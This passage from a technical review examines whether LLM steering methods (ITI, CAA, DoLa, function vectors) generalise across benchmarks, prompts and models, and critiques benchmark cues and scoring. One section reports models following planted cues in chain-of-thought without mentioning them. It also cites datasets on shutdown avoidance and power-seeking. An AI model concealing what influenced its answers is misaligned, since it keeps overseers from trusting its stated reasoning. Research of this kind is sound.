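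Wrong answers tended to be longer under the judge's labels too, so length isn't purely an artefact here. But average answer length alone got a mean AUC of 0.713 on Mistral when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. Janiak and colleagues are right that a complicated detector should have to beat this baseline. Their headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is a little misleading, though, because it takes the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 for a detector based on the model's uncertainty and divides it by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as readers would probably expect, gives 31%.

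The six-feature audit in *Judging by the Cover* has not been applied to the Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets from the original ITI test. GPT-4 wrote the false answers in both sets, so any consistent habit in its wording would affect both. There are hints of such habits in other benchmarks. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Tesic and colleagues (2024) could predict the answers to several multiple-choice benchmarks from single words and word pairs in the prompts. Chandak and colleagues found that a model shown only the answer choices scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which added GPT-4-written wrong answers to MMLU, while guessing would score 10%.

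### When several benchmarks track general ability

Benchmarks can also overlap because stronger models do better on all of them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of dozens of models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, into one measure of general capability. This measure was the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models. TruthfulQA's MC1 score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this measure for chat models and 0.70 for models without chat training. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so by this standard TruthfulQA tested general ability as much as they did.

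Lin, Chua and Evans later accepted that the strongest models now often score highest on TruthfulQA, whereas the largest models did worst in 2021. They argue that a good score requires both background knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth. If every developer trained its models to be truthful, knowledge would explain most of the remaining differences between models, even though the training had worked. The correlation between capability and score therefore doesn't show that TruthfulQA fails to measure truthfulness within a given model.

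For steering, what matters is whether a gain on one benchmark comes with gains on others, and correlations between different models' scores don't show this. A vector that improved a model's general performance would probably raise its TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MMLU scores together, so those three gains couldn't distinguish it from a vector for truth. An arithmetic test might distinguish the two, because truthfulness alone shouldn't help much with arithmetic. ITI lowered mathematics scores in the CORAL experiments, so a general boost is unlikely to explain its effects, at least on the models tested there.

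### Why a steering vector can absorb the cue

A flawed benchmark can mislead researchers about any method, but a steering vector fitted on that benchmark can absorb the flaw. Subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones keeps every average difference between the two groups, including differences in wording. About 25% of correct TruthfulQA answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of incorrect ones. In a simple linear model where being true shifts an activation by t and opening with a negation shifts it by n, the steering vector is

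v = t + (0.25 − 0.06)n = t + 0.19n

If t (truth) and n (negation) are equally long, the vector mostly represents truth. If n is ten times as long as t, as it might be in a layer that mainly encodes wording, negation contributes nearly twice as much as truth. Researchers then often choose the layer, attention heads and steering strength by the score on the same benchmark, which favours settings that exploit the negation cue.

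Even a modest cue can produce a fairly large gain. Suppose that in 24 of 100 binary pairs, only the correct answer starts with a negation, and in 4 others, only the incorrect answer does. An unsteered model gets half of each group right, for a total of 14. A vector that makes the model always choose the negated answer gets all 24 of the first group right and none of the 4, a gain of 10 points on the whole benchmark.

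Turner notes that TruthfulQA's creators intended it for models that hadn't seen examples from it, and cites ITI as a case where researchers used it differently. Turner and Kurzeja also examined a dataset that other researchers had built to make a steering vector for hallucination, and found that choosing the shorter answer was right 65% of the time.

The best evidence that such cues get into methods based on activations comes from another experiment by Namjoo and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on activations from nine models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. On whether juice cleanses remove toxins, for instance, the true answer is a plain statement that healthy organs do this without special diets, while the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They also tested the classifiers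 on 131 factual pairs written without regard to wording. Four of the results, as the share of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, were:

| Classifier's input | Reversed cues, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed cues, trained on TruthfulQA-476 | Natural wording, trained on all 790 pairs | Natural wording, trained on TruthfulQA-476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B activations | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
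| Phi-3.5-mini activations | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B activations | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The classifier on Llama activations did much worse than guessing when the cues pointed to the wrong answer, so it must have learned the wording at least partly instead of the truth. Training on the cleaned set helped significantly for five of the nine models. Random subsets of the same size gave the Llama classifier only 24.2%, so the improvement came from which pairs were removed. Cleaning the data made the classifiers less dependent on the cue but did not make them good at detecting truth. The Llama classifier's 45% after cleaning is still no better than guessing, and even on natural wording none of the nine models got above 68%.

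These results may exaggerate the problem. The false answers with reversed cues are often awkwardly worded. An automatic check flagged 40 of the pairs because rewriting seemed to have changed the claim, although the researchers then checked every pair against sources. The classifiers for the Llama, Phi and Qwen models averaged activations over the final layer, whereas ITI selects individual attention heads throughout the network. Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers, not steering, so a steering vector fitted on the same pairs might depend on the cue more or less than the classifiers did.

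In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested steering with deliberately corrupted training data. For each of six behaviours, they took 800 pairs of examples, replaced some of them, and built a steering vector from the result. Random text mostly shortened the vectors and barely changed their direction. Examples of a different behaviour, such as power-seeking, pulled the vector towards that behaviour, and the steered model began to show it. Performance usually didn't fall much until more than 10–20% of the data was corrupted.

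A surface cue resembles the second kind of corruption because it pushes many examples the same way, so adding more examples won't average it out. Unlike that corruption, the cue sits inside otherwise good examples, which could make it harder to remove. The best repair that Anderson and colleagues found gives less weight to examples far from the average. It was least reliable when the unwanted behaviour pointed in a similar direction to the intended one, so it may also be less reliable for a cue that usually accompanies true answers.

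### Tests that can separate truth from the cue

The easiest check is to hide the question and train a simple classifier on the answers. If the classifier beats guessing, a gain on that benchmark could come from the answers' wording, and researchers should report the classifier's score beside the steered and unsteered scores. They should run this check on both the source and transfer benchmarks. The classifier should be too simple to learn facts, or its score will reflect knowledge as well as wording. A score near guessing is only partly reassuring, because some cues appear only when the question and answer are together.

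If there is a cue, researchers can split the existing questions by whether it favours the true or the false answer. In the example of 100 pairs, steering raises the number of right answers from 12 to 24 where the cue favours the truth and lowers it from 2 to 0 where the cue favours the falsehood. A vector for truth should help in both groups. TruthfulQA has few pairs where the cue favours the falsehood, so a test set with reversed cues is useful. However, the 131-pair set is small, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Researchers can use it to detect a vector that mostly follows wording, but not one that depends on wording only slightly.

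Refitting the vector on TruthfulQA-476 also tests whether the gain depends on the cue. If the gain on new benchmarks disappears after refitting, the cue probably produced much of it. The comparison also needs vectors fitted on random 476-pair subsets, because a smaller training set could weaken the vector by itself.

Free generation removes the answer options, and with them any bias towards an option's position. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write an answer and asking a second model whether it matches a reference. On difficult mathematics problems, where software can check the answers exactly, the second model's grades agreed almost perfectly with the true grades, even when the second model was small (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Multiple-choice grading of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems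 that the tested model couldn't solve without seeing the options.

On TruthfulQA, though, free generation doesn't remove the advantage of saying no. A vector that made a model deny the premise of every question could raise its score for written answers there but lower it on Natural Questions, where most questions ask for a name, date or place. This might partly explain why ITI reduced the share of true written answers on Natural Questions in the TruthFlow experiments, although a vector that was too strong could have done the same. Counting how often the steered model denies a true premise would help distinguish these two explanations.

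## Does a steering effect carry over to other datasets and prompts?

A small transfer gain, such as the 1.5 points that Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) added on TriviaQA, could mean that the direction from TruthfulQA suits TriviaQA badly, or that steering does little on TriviaQA whatever the direction. To tell which, a researcher also has to fit a vector on TriviaQA and measure its gain. Tan, Chanin and colleagues made this comparison in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They also found that steering was unreliable on many datasets even when they fitted and tested the vector on the same kind of data.

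### Steerability and relative steerability

Tan and colleagues used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method for computing steering vectors. Each training example is a question with two options, one of which shows the target behaviour. CAA records the model's activation at each option's letter, subtracts the other option's activation from the target option's, and averages these differences over the training set. The researchers then add this average, multiplied by the steering strength α, to the activation at the last token of a new question.

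They did this for 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA. Most came from a large collection of questions that a language model had written about beliefs, personality and AI risk, such as whether the model answering wants more power. They tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

To score an answer, Tan and colleagues took the logit of the target option's letter minus the logit of the other letter. (A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.) They averaged this difference over the test questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it reduces to

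s(v, D) = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

where m(α) is the mean logit difference on dataset D at strength α, and the sums run over the strengths. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength adds 1 to the mean logit difference, which for a single question multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 2.7.

For transfer, they divided the slope of a vector from setting A by the slope of a vector fitted on the target setting B:

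relative steerability = s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B)

They first rescaled the vectors to the same length, since a longer vector would otherwise seem more effective. Suppose v_A comes from plain questions, and D_B contains similar questions preceded by the instruction "You believe you are being watched by humans." On D_B, at strengths −1, 0 and 1, v_A gives mean logit differences of −0.8, −0.1 and 0.4, so its slope is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The vector fitted on D_B gives −1.2, −0.1 and 0.8, a slope of 1.0. Relative steerability is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, so v_A has 60% of the effect of the vector fitted on D_B.

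Neither number measures improvement on a benchmark. A vector that moves every logit difference from −4 to −2 has a steep slope but changes no answers. The ratio also doesn't show how large the effect is, since two nearly useless vectors with slopes of 0.1 have a relative steerability of 1. Tan and colleagues' analysis of the ratio excluded cases where the local vector's slope was below 0.25, because they considered a ratio of two small numbers to be mostly noise.

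### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also fitted a slope for each question separately. On every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the target. On several datasets nearly half the questions were anti-steerable in this way. This is easy to miss in an average. If 60 questions have a slope of 1.4 and 40 have a slope of −0.6, the mean slope is still 0.6, even though steering has the wrong effect on 40% of the questions.

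Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues had used one layer per model for every dataset, so they searched the layers again for the datasets with the worst results. The best layer was nearly always the one they had already used, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the weak response.

The answer letter explained part of the spread. On some datasets, steering worked much better when the target option was B than when it was A, and on others the reverse. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering usually worked better when the target was "Yes". In these cases, the slope of the logit difference against steering strength depends on the target option. The familiar bias towards the letter A is different, because it shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every strength and so doesn't change the slope. Tan and colleagues had already randomised which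 letter was the target in the training data, so balancing the data is not enough to prevent the effect. Correcting the model's output probabilities for a bias towards one letter is not enough either.

This bias can make a vector seem to transfer well or badly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. For example, a vector might have a slope of 1.6 when the target is B and −0.4 when it is A. Its steerability would be 0.6 on a balanced test set, 1.2 on a dataset where the target is B in 80% of the questions, and 0 on one where it is B in 20%. Reporting the slope separately for each letter would reveal the problem. Of the three benchmarks in the original ITI transfer test, MMLU is the most exposed to this bias, because researchers usually score it by answer letter.

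Tan and colleagues found that, on many datasets, letters and wording together left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

### Changing the instructions around the question

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by keeping the dataset the same and adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For TruthfulQA, the instructions were "You always respond truthfully" and "You always respond untruthfully". They put this text either before the question or in the system message, the standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's text. In two of the four tests, they fitted a vector without an added instruction and applied it to questions that had one. In the other two, they fitted the vector under one system message and applied it to prompts where the user's message contained the opposite instruction.

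If steering worked well on a dataset under the original prompt, it mostly worked well under the new prompts too. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. However, a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if the new prompts had halved steerability on every dataset. Steerability fell on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen, and it fell far more on some datasets than on others.

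Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If the relationship is real, it is a practical problem, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't already show.

At least one instruction appears to be wrong. The "positive" instruction listed for the dataset on the belief that AIs are *not* an existential threat states that they very likely are. An error in one dataset out of 40 wouldn't change the overall correlations much.

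This design isolates the effect of a prompt, because the subject and answer format stay the same. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a vector from one dataset works on another. They also tested only multiple choice, citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally agreed with results on written answers. That agreement may not hold for truthfulness, because steering in the later ITI experiments helped on choices between given answers and hurt on written ones, although those experiments used different models.

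### One steering strength for eight behaviours

Researchers can also adjust the steering strength for each new test to get a good result. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *FaithSteer-BENCH* by using held-out questions from several datasets to choose one strength for each combination of method and model, then keeping it for all the final tests. The strength was 1 for CAA and, on most models, 20 for the other three methods.

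Two of those other methods use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The third is called ITI, but unlike the 2023 method, it steers a whole layer instead of selected attention heads and uses the direction learned by a linear classifier, which was the less effective choice in the 2023 experiments.

The eight datasets cover behaviours such as refusal, hallucination and a wish to avoid being shut down. "Accuracy" is the share of questions on which the model picks the option showing the target behaviour, so a high score on the hallucination set means the model often picks the hallucinated answer. On that set, CAA raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.84 for Llama-2-7B-Chat but only from 0.52 to 0.56 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

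There are reasons to doubt both figures. Ding and colleagues report identical results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the hallucination set and on a dataset about accepting new goals, for the unsteered model and all four methods. This is almost certainly a copying error. The hallucination figures are probably the wrong ones, because they put one of the PCA methods at 0.28 under the ordinary prompt, while its accuracy on the same set was between 0.62 and 0.74 under several altered prompts that should have made steering harder. For Qwen, the gain may be only two questions. Every ordinary-prompt accuracy on the hallucination set is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 test questions, so a rise from 0.52 to 0.56 would be two more correct answers.

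A steering strength that suits most behaviours can be harmful for one of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ITI method raised accuracy on refusal from 0.66 to 0.82 but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.54 on a dataset about preferring immediate rewards. Excluding two datasets with duplicated results, CAA improved this model's accuracy on every dataset, by amounts ranging from 2 points on self-awareness to 25 on survival instinct.

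Ding and colleagues fitted a new vector for each behaviour, so their test shows how well a fitting method and a steering strength carry over to other behaviours, but it can't show whether a single vector does.

### Three pass-or-fail gates

Ding and colleagues judged these results against three requirements, which they call gates. They fixed the thresholds after inspecting results on separate development data.

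| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The mean probability of the target option is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15; accuracy has risen by at least 0.05; the variance across questions is at most 0.020 |
| Utility | Average accuracy on four general-ability benchmarks has fallen by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | Under the worst altered prompt, the probability of the target option is at least 80% of its value under the ordinary prompt |

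The variance requirement is a sensible way to handle anti-steerable questions because it penalises a method that helps greatly on some questions and hurts on others. However, *FaithSteer-BENCH* defines this variance inconsistently, in one part as the variance of the change in probability and in another as the variance of right and wrong answers. Only the first definition fits the reported values.

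Ding and colleagues report full verdicts for one dataset, refusal, on which they tested two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the probability by 0.12 to 0.77, but the rise was too small to pass. On Gemma-7B, the rise of 0.16 was large enough, but the final probability of 0.58 was too low. CAA passed the utility gate on all four models, while ITI failed it on all four.

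The control thresholds can also be applied to the published results for the other datasets. None of the 128 combinations of eight datasets, four models and four methods passes, so current methods miss a strict standard. The underlying scores are more informative than the pass/fail results, which can't be used to rank the methods because a useful improvement and no improvement at all both count as a fail.

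### Reworded, translated and encoded questions

Of the robustness gate's six stress tests, one fits the vector on less data and the other five alter the prompt. On the refusal set, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2 changed the probability of the target option by at most 0.05, sometimes raising it. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the probability in seven of eight combinations, by up to 0.10. Adding an instruction to always take the side of humans lowered it by up to 0.18, but made almost no difference for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

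By far the largest losses came from putting the questions in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The probability of the target option was then between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, about what guessing between two options would give. The most likely reason is that these models couldn't read the questions, so we can learn little about steering from this result.

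It does, however, determine which methods pass. A model that guesses has a probability of about 0.50. To pass the control gate, a method needs at least 0.70 under the ordinary prompt, and 0.50 is only 71% of 0.70, below the 80% that the robustness gate requires. Any method that passes the control gate would then fail the robustness gate. The only combination that passed the robustness gate, CAA on Gemma-7B, started at just 0.58, so its drop to 0.48 still left it with about 83% of its original score.

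The robustness score has a more general weakness, which is that it compares the steered model only with itself. Suppose a new prompt lowers the unsteered model's probability from 0.65 to 0.55 and the steered model's from 0.77 to 0.67. Steering adds 0.12 both times, yet the score reports that 13% of the control has gone. The share of the gain that survives would be a better measure:

(steered − unsteered, new prompt) / (steered − unsteered, original prompt)

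Some of the losses that Ding and colleagues attribute to fragile steering may come from changes in the underlying model's behaviour. Readers cannot calculate how much, because the paper gives no unsteered scores for the altered prompts.

### Training on one dataset and steering on another

Researchers can measure transfer by fitting a steering vector on each dataset and testing every vector on every dataset. The results form a transfer matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set, and the two sets are the same along the diagonal. Whole rows will be high if some vectors are better than others, and whole columns will be high if some datasets are easier to steer. The original ITI test supplies only one row of such a matrix, so we can't tell from it whether 1.5 points on TriviaQA is a poor result.

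Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) reported complete matrices for more recent models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a cue to each question that pointed to a wrong option, such as the claimed opinion of a Stanford professor. They then checked whether the model mentioned the cue in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Models often follow such cues without saying so. The steering vector was the mean activation over responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean over responses that didn't.

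Because they ran each question with and without steering, they could count both kinds of change:

change in mention rate = (responses that began mentioning the cue − responses that stopped) / all responses

The largest of their three models, Gemma-3 12B, was the only one on which steering worked reliably. With the professor cue and a vector fitted on the same dataset, the results were:

| Dataset | Began mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
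|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 16% | +6 points |

Steering altered far more responses on GPQA than on BBH, but the net change does not show this because many of the GPQA responses changed in the wrong direction. The vector may have opposite effects on different questions, or it may disturb the model's reasoning in no particular direction.

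In the matrices, the effect of a vector depended much more on the dataset it was tested on than on the dataset it came from. Vectors from BBH and GPQA had a large effect on MMLU, while a vector from MMLU had a much smaller effect on GPQA. Over all pairs of different datasets and all three models, the effect of a transferred vector had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. For the four kinds of cue, all tested on GPQA, these correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. In Tan and colleagues' terms, relative steerability was close to 1 wherever there was an effect to transfer.

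The figure of 0.97 overstates the strength of the evidence for this. Both numbers in each pair come from the same test questions and the same unsteered run, so a chance fluctuation raises or lowers them together. Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the questions in half and taking one number from each half, which lowered the correlations to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues. Using half the questions also makes each number noisier. After adjusting for this noise, both correlations were consistent with 1, but the adjustment is imprecise for the cues. Much of the pattern across datasets probably also depends on one column, Gemma on MMLU, since most other effects were small.

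They also conclude that a vector can be useful on other datasets even when it does nothing on its own training set. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from MMLU and BBH had no positive effect on their own datasets but had one on GPQA. GPQA's own vector had an effect of +5 points there, but with 136 questions, of which 15% changed one way and 10% the other, the 90% margin of error is about 7 points. All the GPQA results also share one unsteered run, so an unusually low mention rate in that run would make every vector look helpful. Given these two problems, the conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis worth testing.

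The matrices may show that all the vectors capture a shared tendency to disclose influences, which has the most room to increase on MMLU. Alternatively, many different disturbances might produce the same result on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues also used optimisation to find vectors that make the model likely to write suitable sentences. On GPQA with the professor cue, these were almost at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors, yet on MMLU all four ways of building a vector gave gains between 24 and 28 points. Only 3% of responses on MMLU changed the wrong way, which makes random disturbance a less likely explanation. Steering with random vectors of the same length, as Li and colleagues did on TruthfulQA, would be a stronger test.

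A similar change in score can also come from different behaviour on different datasets. On MMLU, the share of cue-following responses that concealed the cue fell from 31% to 5%, as intended. On GPQA, it fell only from 39% to 37%. Most of the extra mentions of the cue on GPQA came from responses that hadn't followed it, so the model may have been reporting a cue that hadn't affected its answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer across datasets with only one cue, and transfer across cues on only one dataset, so they never tested a vector on a new cue and a new dataset at once. They chose the layer separately for each training setting, so the difference between MMLU and GPQA on the diagonal could partly be due to a difference in layers. A single language model judged every response, and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

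### Why some vectors are unreliable

A difference-of-means vector is the average of the activation differences across training questions, so it works badly when those differences point in conflicting directions. Suppose three questions give differences of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their mean is about (0.33, 0), a third of the length of each difference, because the third cancels one of the others. A higher steering strength can restore the length, but the vector still pushes the third question away from the target. If two questions instead gave (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the mean would be (0.8, 0). Only the irrelevant second entry would cancel, and the vector would fit both questions reasonably well.

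In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether steering is more reliable for behaviours whose training differences agree more closely with the steering vector. He fitted CAA vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the two-option datasets that Tan and colleagues had drawn on. He measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Steering was less reliable on the datasets with lower agreement, a problem Wang and colleagues had suspected with truthfulness.

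Steering was also more reliable when the activations for target and other options were well separated along the steering vector. If the two groups average 2 and 0 along the vector with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 2 moves a typical activation from one group into the other. If the standard deviation is 4, the groups mostly overlap, and the same shift no longer moves an activation clearly from one group to the other. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations are consistent with this explanation, but they don't rule out simpler ones. For example, badly written questions could both scatter the differences and make the behaviour hard to steer.

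Both measures need only the training activations, so researchers can calculate them before steering. It is less clear whether they predict transfer, because they describe how well a vector fits its own training set, and in Nguyen and colleagues' results the test set matters more. Researchers could instead measure the separation on the new benchmark by projecting activations from its labelled pairs onto the old vector. In the same work, though, how accurately a probe detected cue mentions was unrelated to how well steering worked across the four cues on GPQA, and on Gemma-3 12B the cue that was easiest to detect had the smallest steering effect. This is weak evidence against Braun's measure, because those probes overfitted badly and used their own directions.

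The evidence so far suggests that similarity between steering vectors is an unreliable guide to whether a vector from one dataset will work on another. Braun fitted vectors with seven types of training prompt and found that they pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. On Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector worked on MMLU even though its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. On Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets were more alike, with similarities between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering had little effect.

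## Does a steering effect carry over to other models?

A method can raise one model's scores on many benchmarks and still depend on a peculiarity of that model, and testing the same model on more benchmarks won't reveal this. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that had worked well on a few models and tested them on up to 36. Many of the gains shrank, and some disappeared.

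### How DoLa works

One of the three methods is DoLa, or "Decoding by Contrasting Layers". A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) argued that factual knowledge mostly enters in the later layers. A plausible wrong word may already be likely in the early layers, while the right word becomes likely only near the last layer. DoLa therefore favours words whose probability has grown between an earlier layer and the last one.

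For each new token, the method has four steps.

1. Compute the next-token probabilities at the final layer, q_N, and at a set of earlier candidate layers.
2. Choose the candidate layer M whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two probability distributions).
3. Give each token x the score F(x) = log(q_N(x) / q_M(x)) if q_N(x) is at least c times the highest probability in q_N, and −∞ otherwise.
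4. Apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The cutoff c, set to 0.1 in the original paper, removes tokens with very low probability at the final layer. Without it, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a high score.

Suppose we ask the model for the capital of Washington State. The final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40, while the early layer gives them 0.50 and 0.05. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by the early layer's gives ratios of 1 and 8. If no other token passes the cutoff, the new probabilities are 0.11 and 0.89, and the model answers "Olympia". DoLa changes the output probabilities, not the activations, so it isn't steering in the strict sense used here, although Da Silva and colleagues include it.

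In the original tests on LLaMA-7B, DoLa improved results on TruthfulQA, on StrategyQA (a test of multi-step reasoning) and on both parts of FACTOR, where a model must pick the one factually correct continuation of a passage. It slightly lowered accuracy on math word problems. Chuang and colleagues also reported mostly gains on the same tests with three larger LLaMA models.

### DoLa on ten models

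Da Silva and colleagues repeated the DoLa tests on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR with ten models. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers, then six cutoffs with the best range, and reported the setting with the highest score. Choosing settings on the test questions favours DoLa, since some settings will do well by luck.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1, without DoLa | TruthfulQA MC1, with DoLa | FACTOR, without DoLa | FACTOR, with DoLa |
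|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
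| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Only LLaMA 7B, which the original paper had also tested, improved clearly on both benchmarks. With 817 questions, each TruthfulQA score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so most of the smaller changes could be noise. The drop on Qwen 2 72B is less likely to be noise, because all nine settings tried on that model scored below 0.44. The average change in MC1 over the ten models is close to zero, but that average is misleading because the method raised MC1 by 6 points on one model and lowered it by 5 on another.

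Some of the unsteered scores are uncertain, though the likely corrections would not turn a loss into a gain. An appendix to the same paper shows Qwen 2 7B rising from 0.355 to 0.373, but the unsteered figures there match DoLa's results for one range of layers on all three TruthfulQA metrics, so they are probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, the main results appear to list DoLa's scores as the unsteered ones, and the appendix shows a fall from 0.37 to 0.35.

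Pythia gained on TruthfulQA and lost on FACTOR, partly because of the settings. Its TruthfulQA gain came from removing the cutoff (c = 0), but doing so on FACTOR lowered its accuracy to 0.28, close to chance for four options, even with the range of layers that worked best for FACTOR. On LLaMA 7B, DoLa also needed different settings for the two benchmarks: the upper half of the layers and no cutoff for TruthfulQA, and the lower half and a cutoff of 0.1 for FACTOR. With the upper half and a cutoff of 0.1, FACTOR accuracy was 0.54, below the unsteered 0.58.

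To look for a cause, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. In the models they examined, both stayed low and then jumped at the same late layer. An early layer that gives both answers similarly low probabilities does little to help tell them apart. OLMo's training checkpoints already showed this pattern after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage of training, common in newer models, that the researchers had suspected of causing it. Why LLaMA 7B benefits so much more than the others remains unexplained.

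### A scoring choice that doubled one gain

The original paper reported a much larger improvement on MC2, the share of probability that goes to the true answers. On LLaMA 7B, MC2 rose from 0.41 to 0.64. With correctly normalised probabilities, Da Silva and colleagues got 0.52, so about half of the reported gain came from incorrect normalisation.

The difference is the softmax in DoLa's last step. Researchers score a whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the total. Without the softmax, the sum uses the raw scores F(x), which were positive here, so every extra token raises the total.

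Suppose a true answer has 10 tokens and a false one has 6. If every token has a raw score of 0.5, the totals are 5 and 3, and the true answer gets 88% of the probability. If every token instead has a log-probability of −0.5, the totals are −5 and −3, and the true answer gets 12%. The only difference is that the four extra tokens raise the true answer's total in the first calculation and lower it in the second. The first calculation will therefore favour true answers on a benchmark where they tend to be longer.

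Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they skipped the softmax, for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task only, because the scores were better. The appendix gives results both ways, and their normalised MC2 was 0.522, almost exactly what the replication found two years later. But the main results include only the higher score, and readers would have had to know about the length effect to see why this choice mattered.

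Da Silva and colleagues then gave the ordinary model a similar bonus for length. They shifted its logits so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. Adding the same number to every logit can't change which token the model prefers, so this gives the model no new information about truth. MC2 still rose on all ten models. For LLaMA 7B, it rose to 0.62, matching their result for DoLa without the softmax, and MC1 rose to 0.32, matching DoLa with the softmax. DoLa's remaining MC1 gain is therefore weak evidence of better factual recall, though this doesn't prove that the gain comes from length.

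The error doesn't affect written answers, because a softmax doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so the model still writes the same word. In the original tests, DoLa raised the share of written answers that were true and informative by 12 to 17 points on the four LLaMA models, and from 26.6% to 46.0% on MPT-7B, a model from another developer. Da Silva and colleagues say that the original paper covered only the LLaMA family, but it also tested MPT-7B and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, where DoLa failed. They did not repeat the written test, because it relied on a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers. Their results show that DoLa's multiple-choice gains are mostly specific to LLaMA 7B, but don't show whether its written gains carry over to newer models.

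### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods start from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will usually continue with "slow". Both methods are meant to represent the task as a single vector, so the model can do it without the examples.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a function vector from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most, and added the resulting vector to the activation at the last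 token, about a third of the way through the model.

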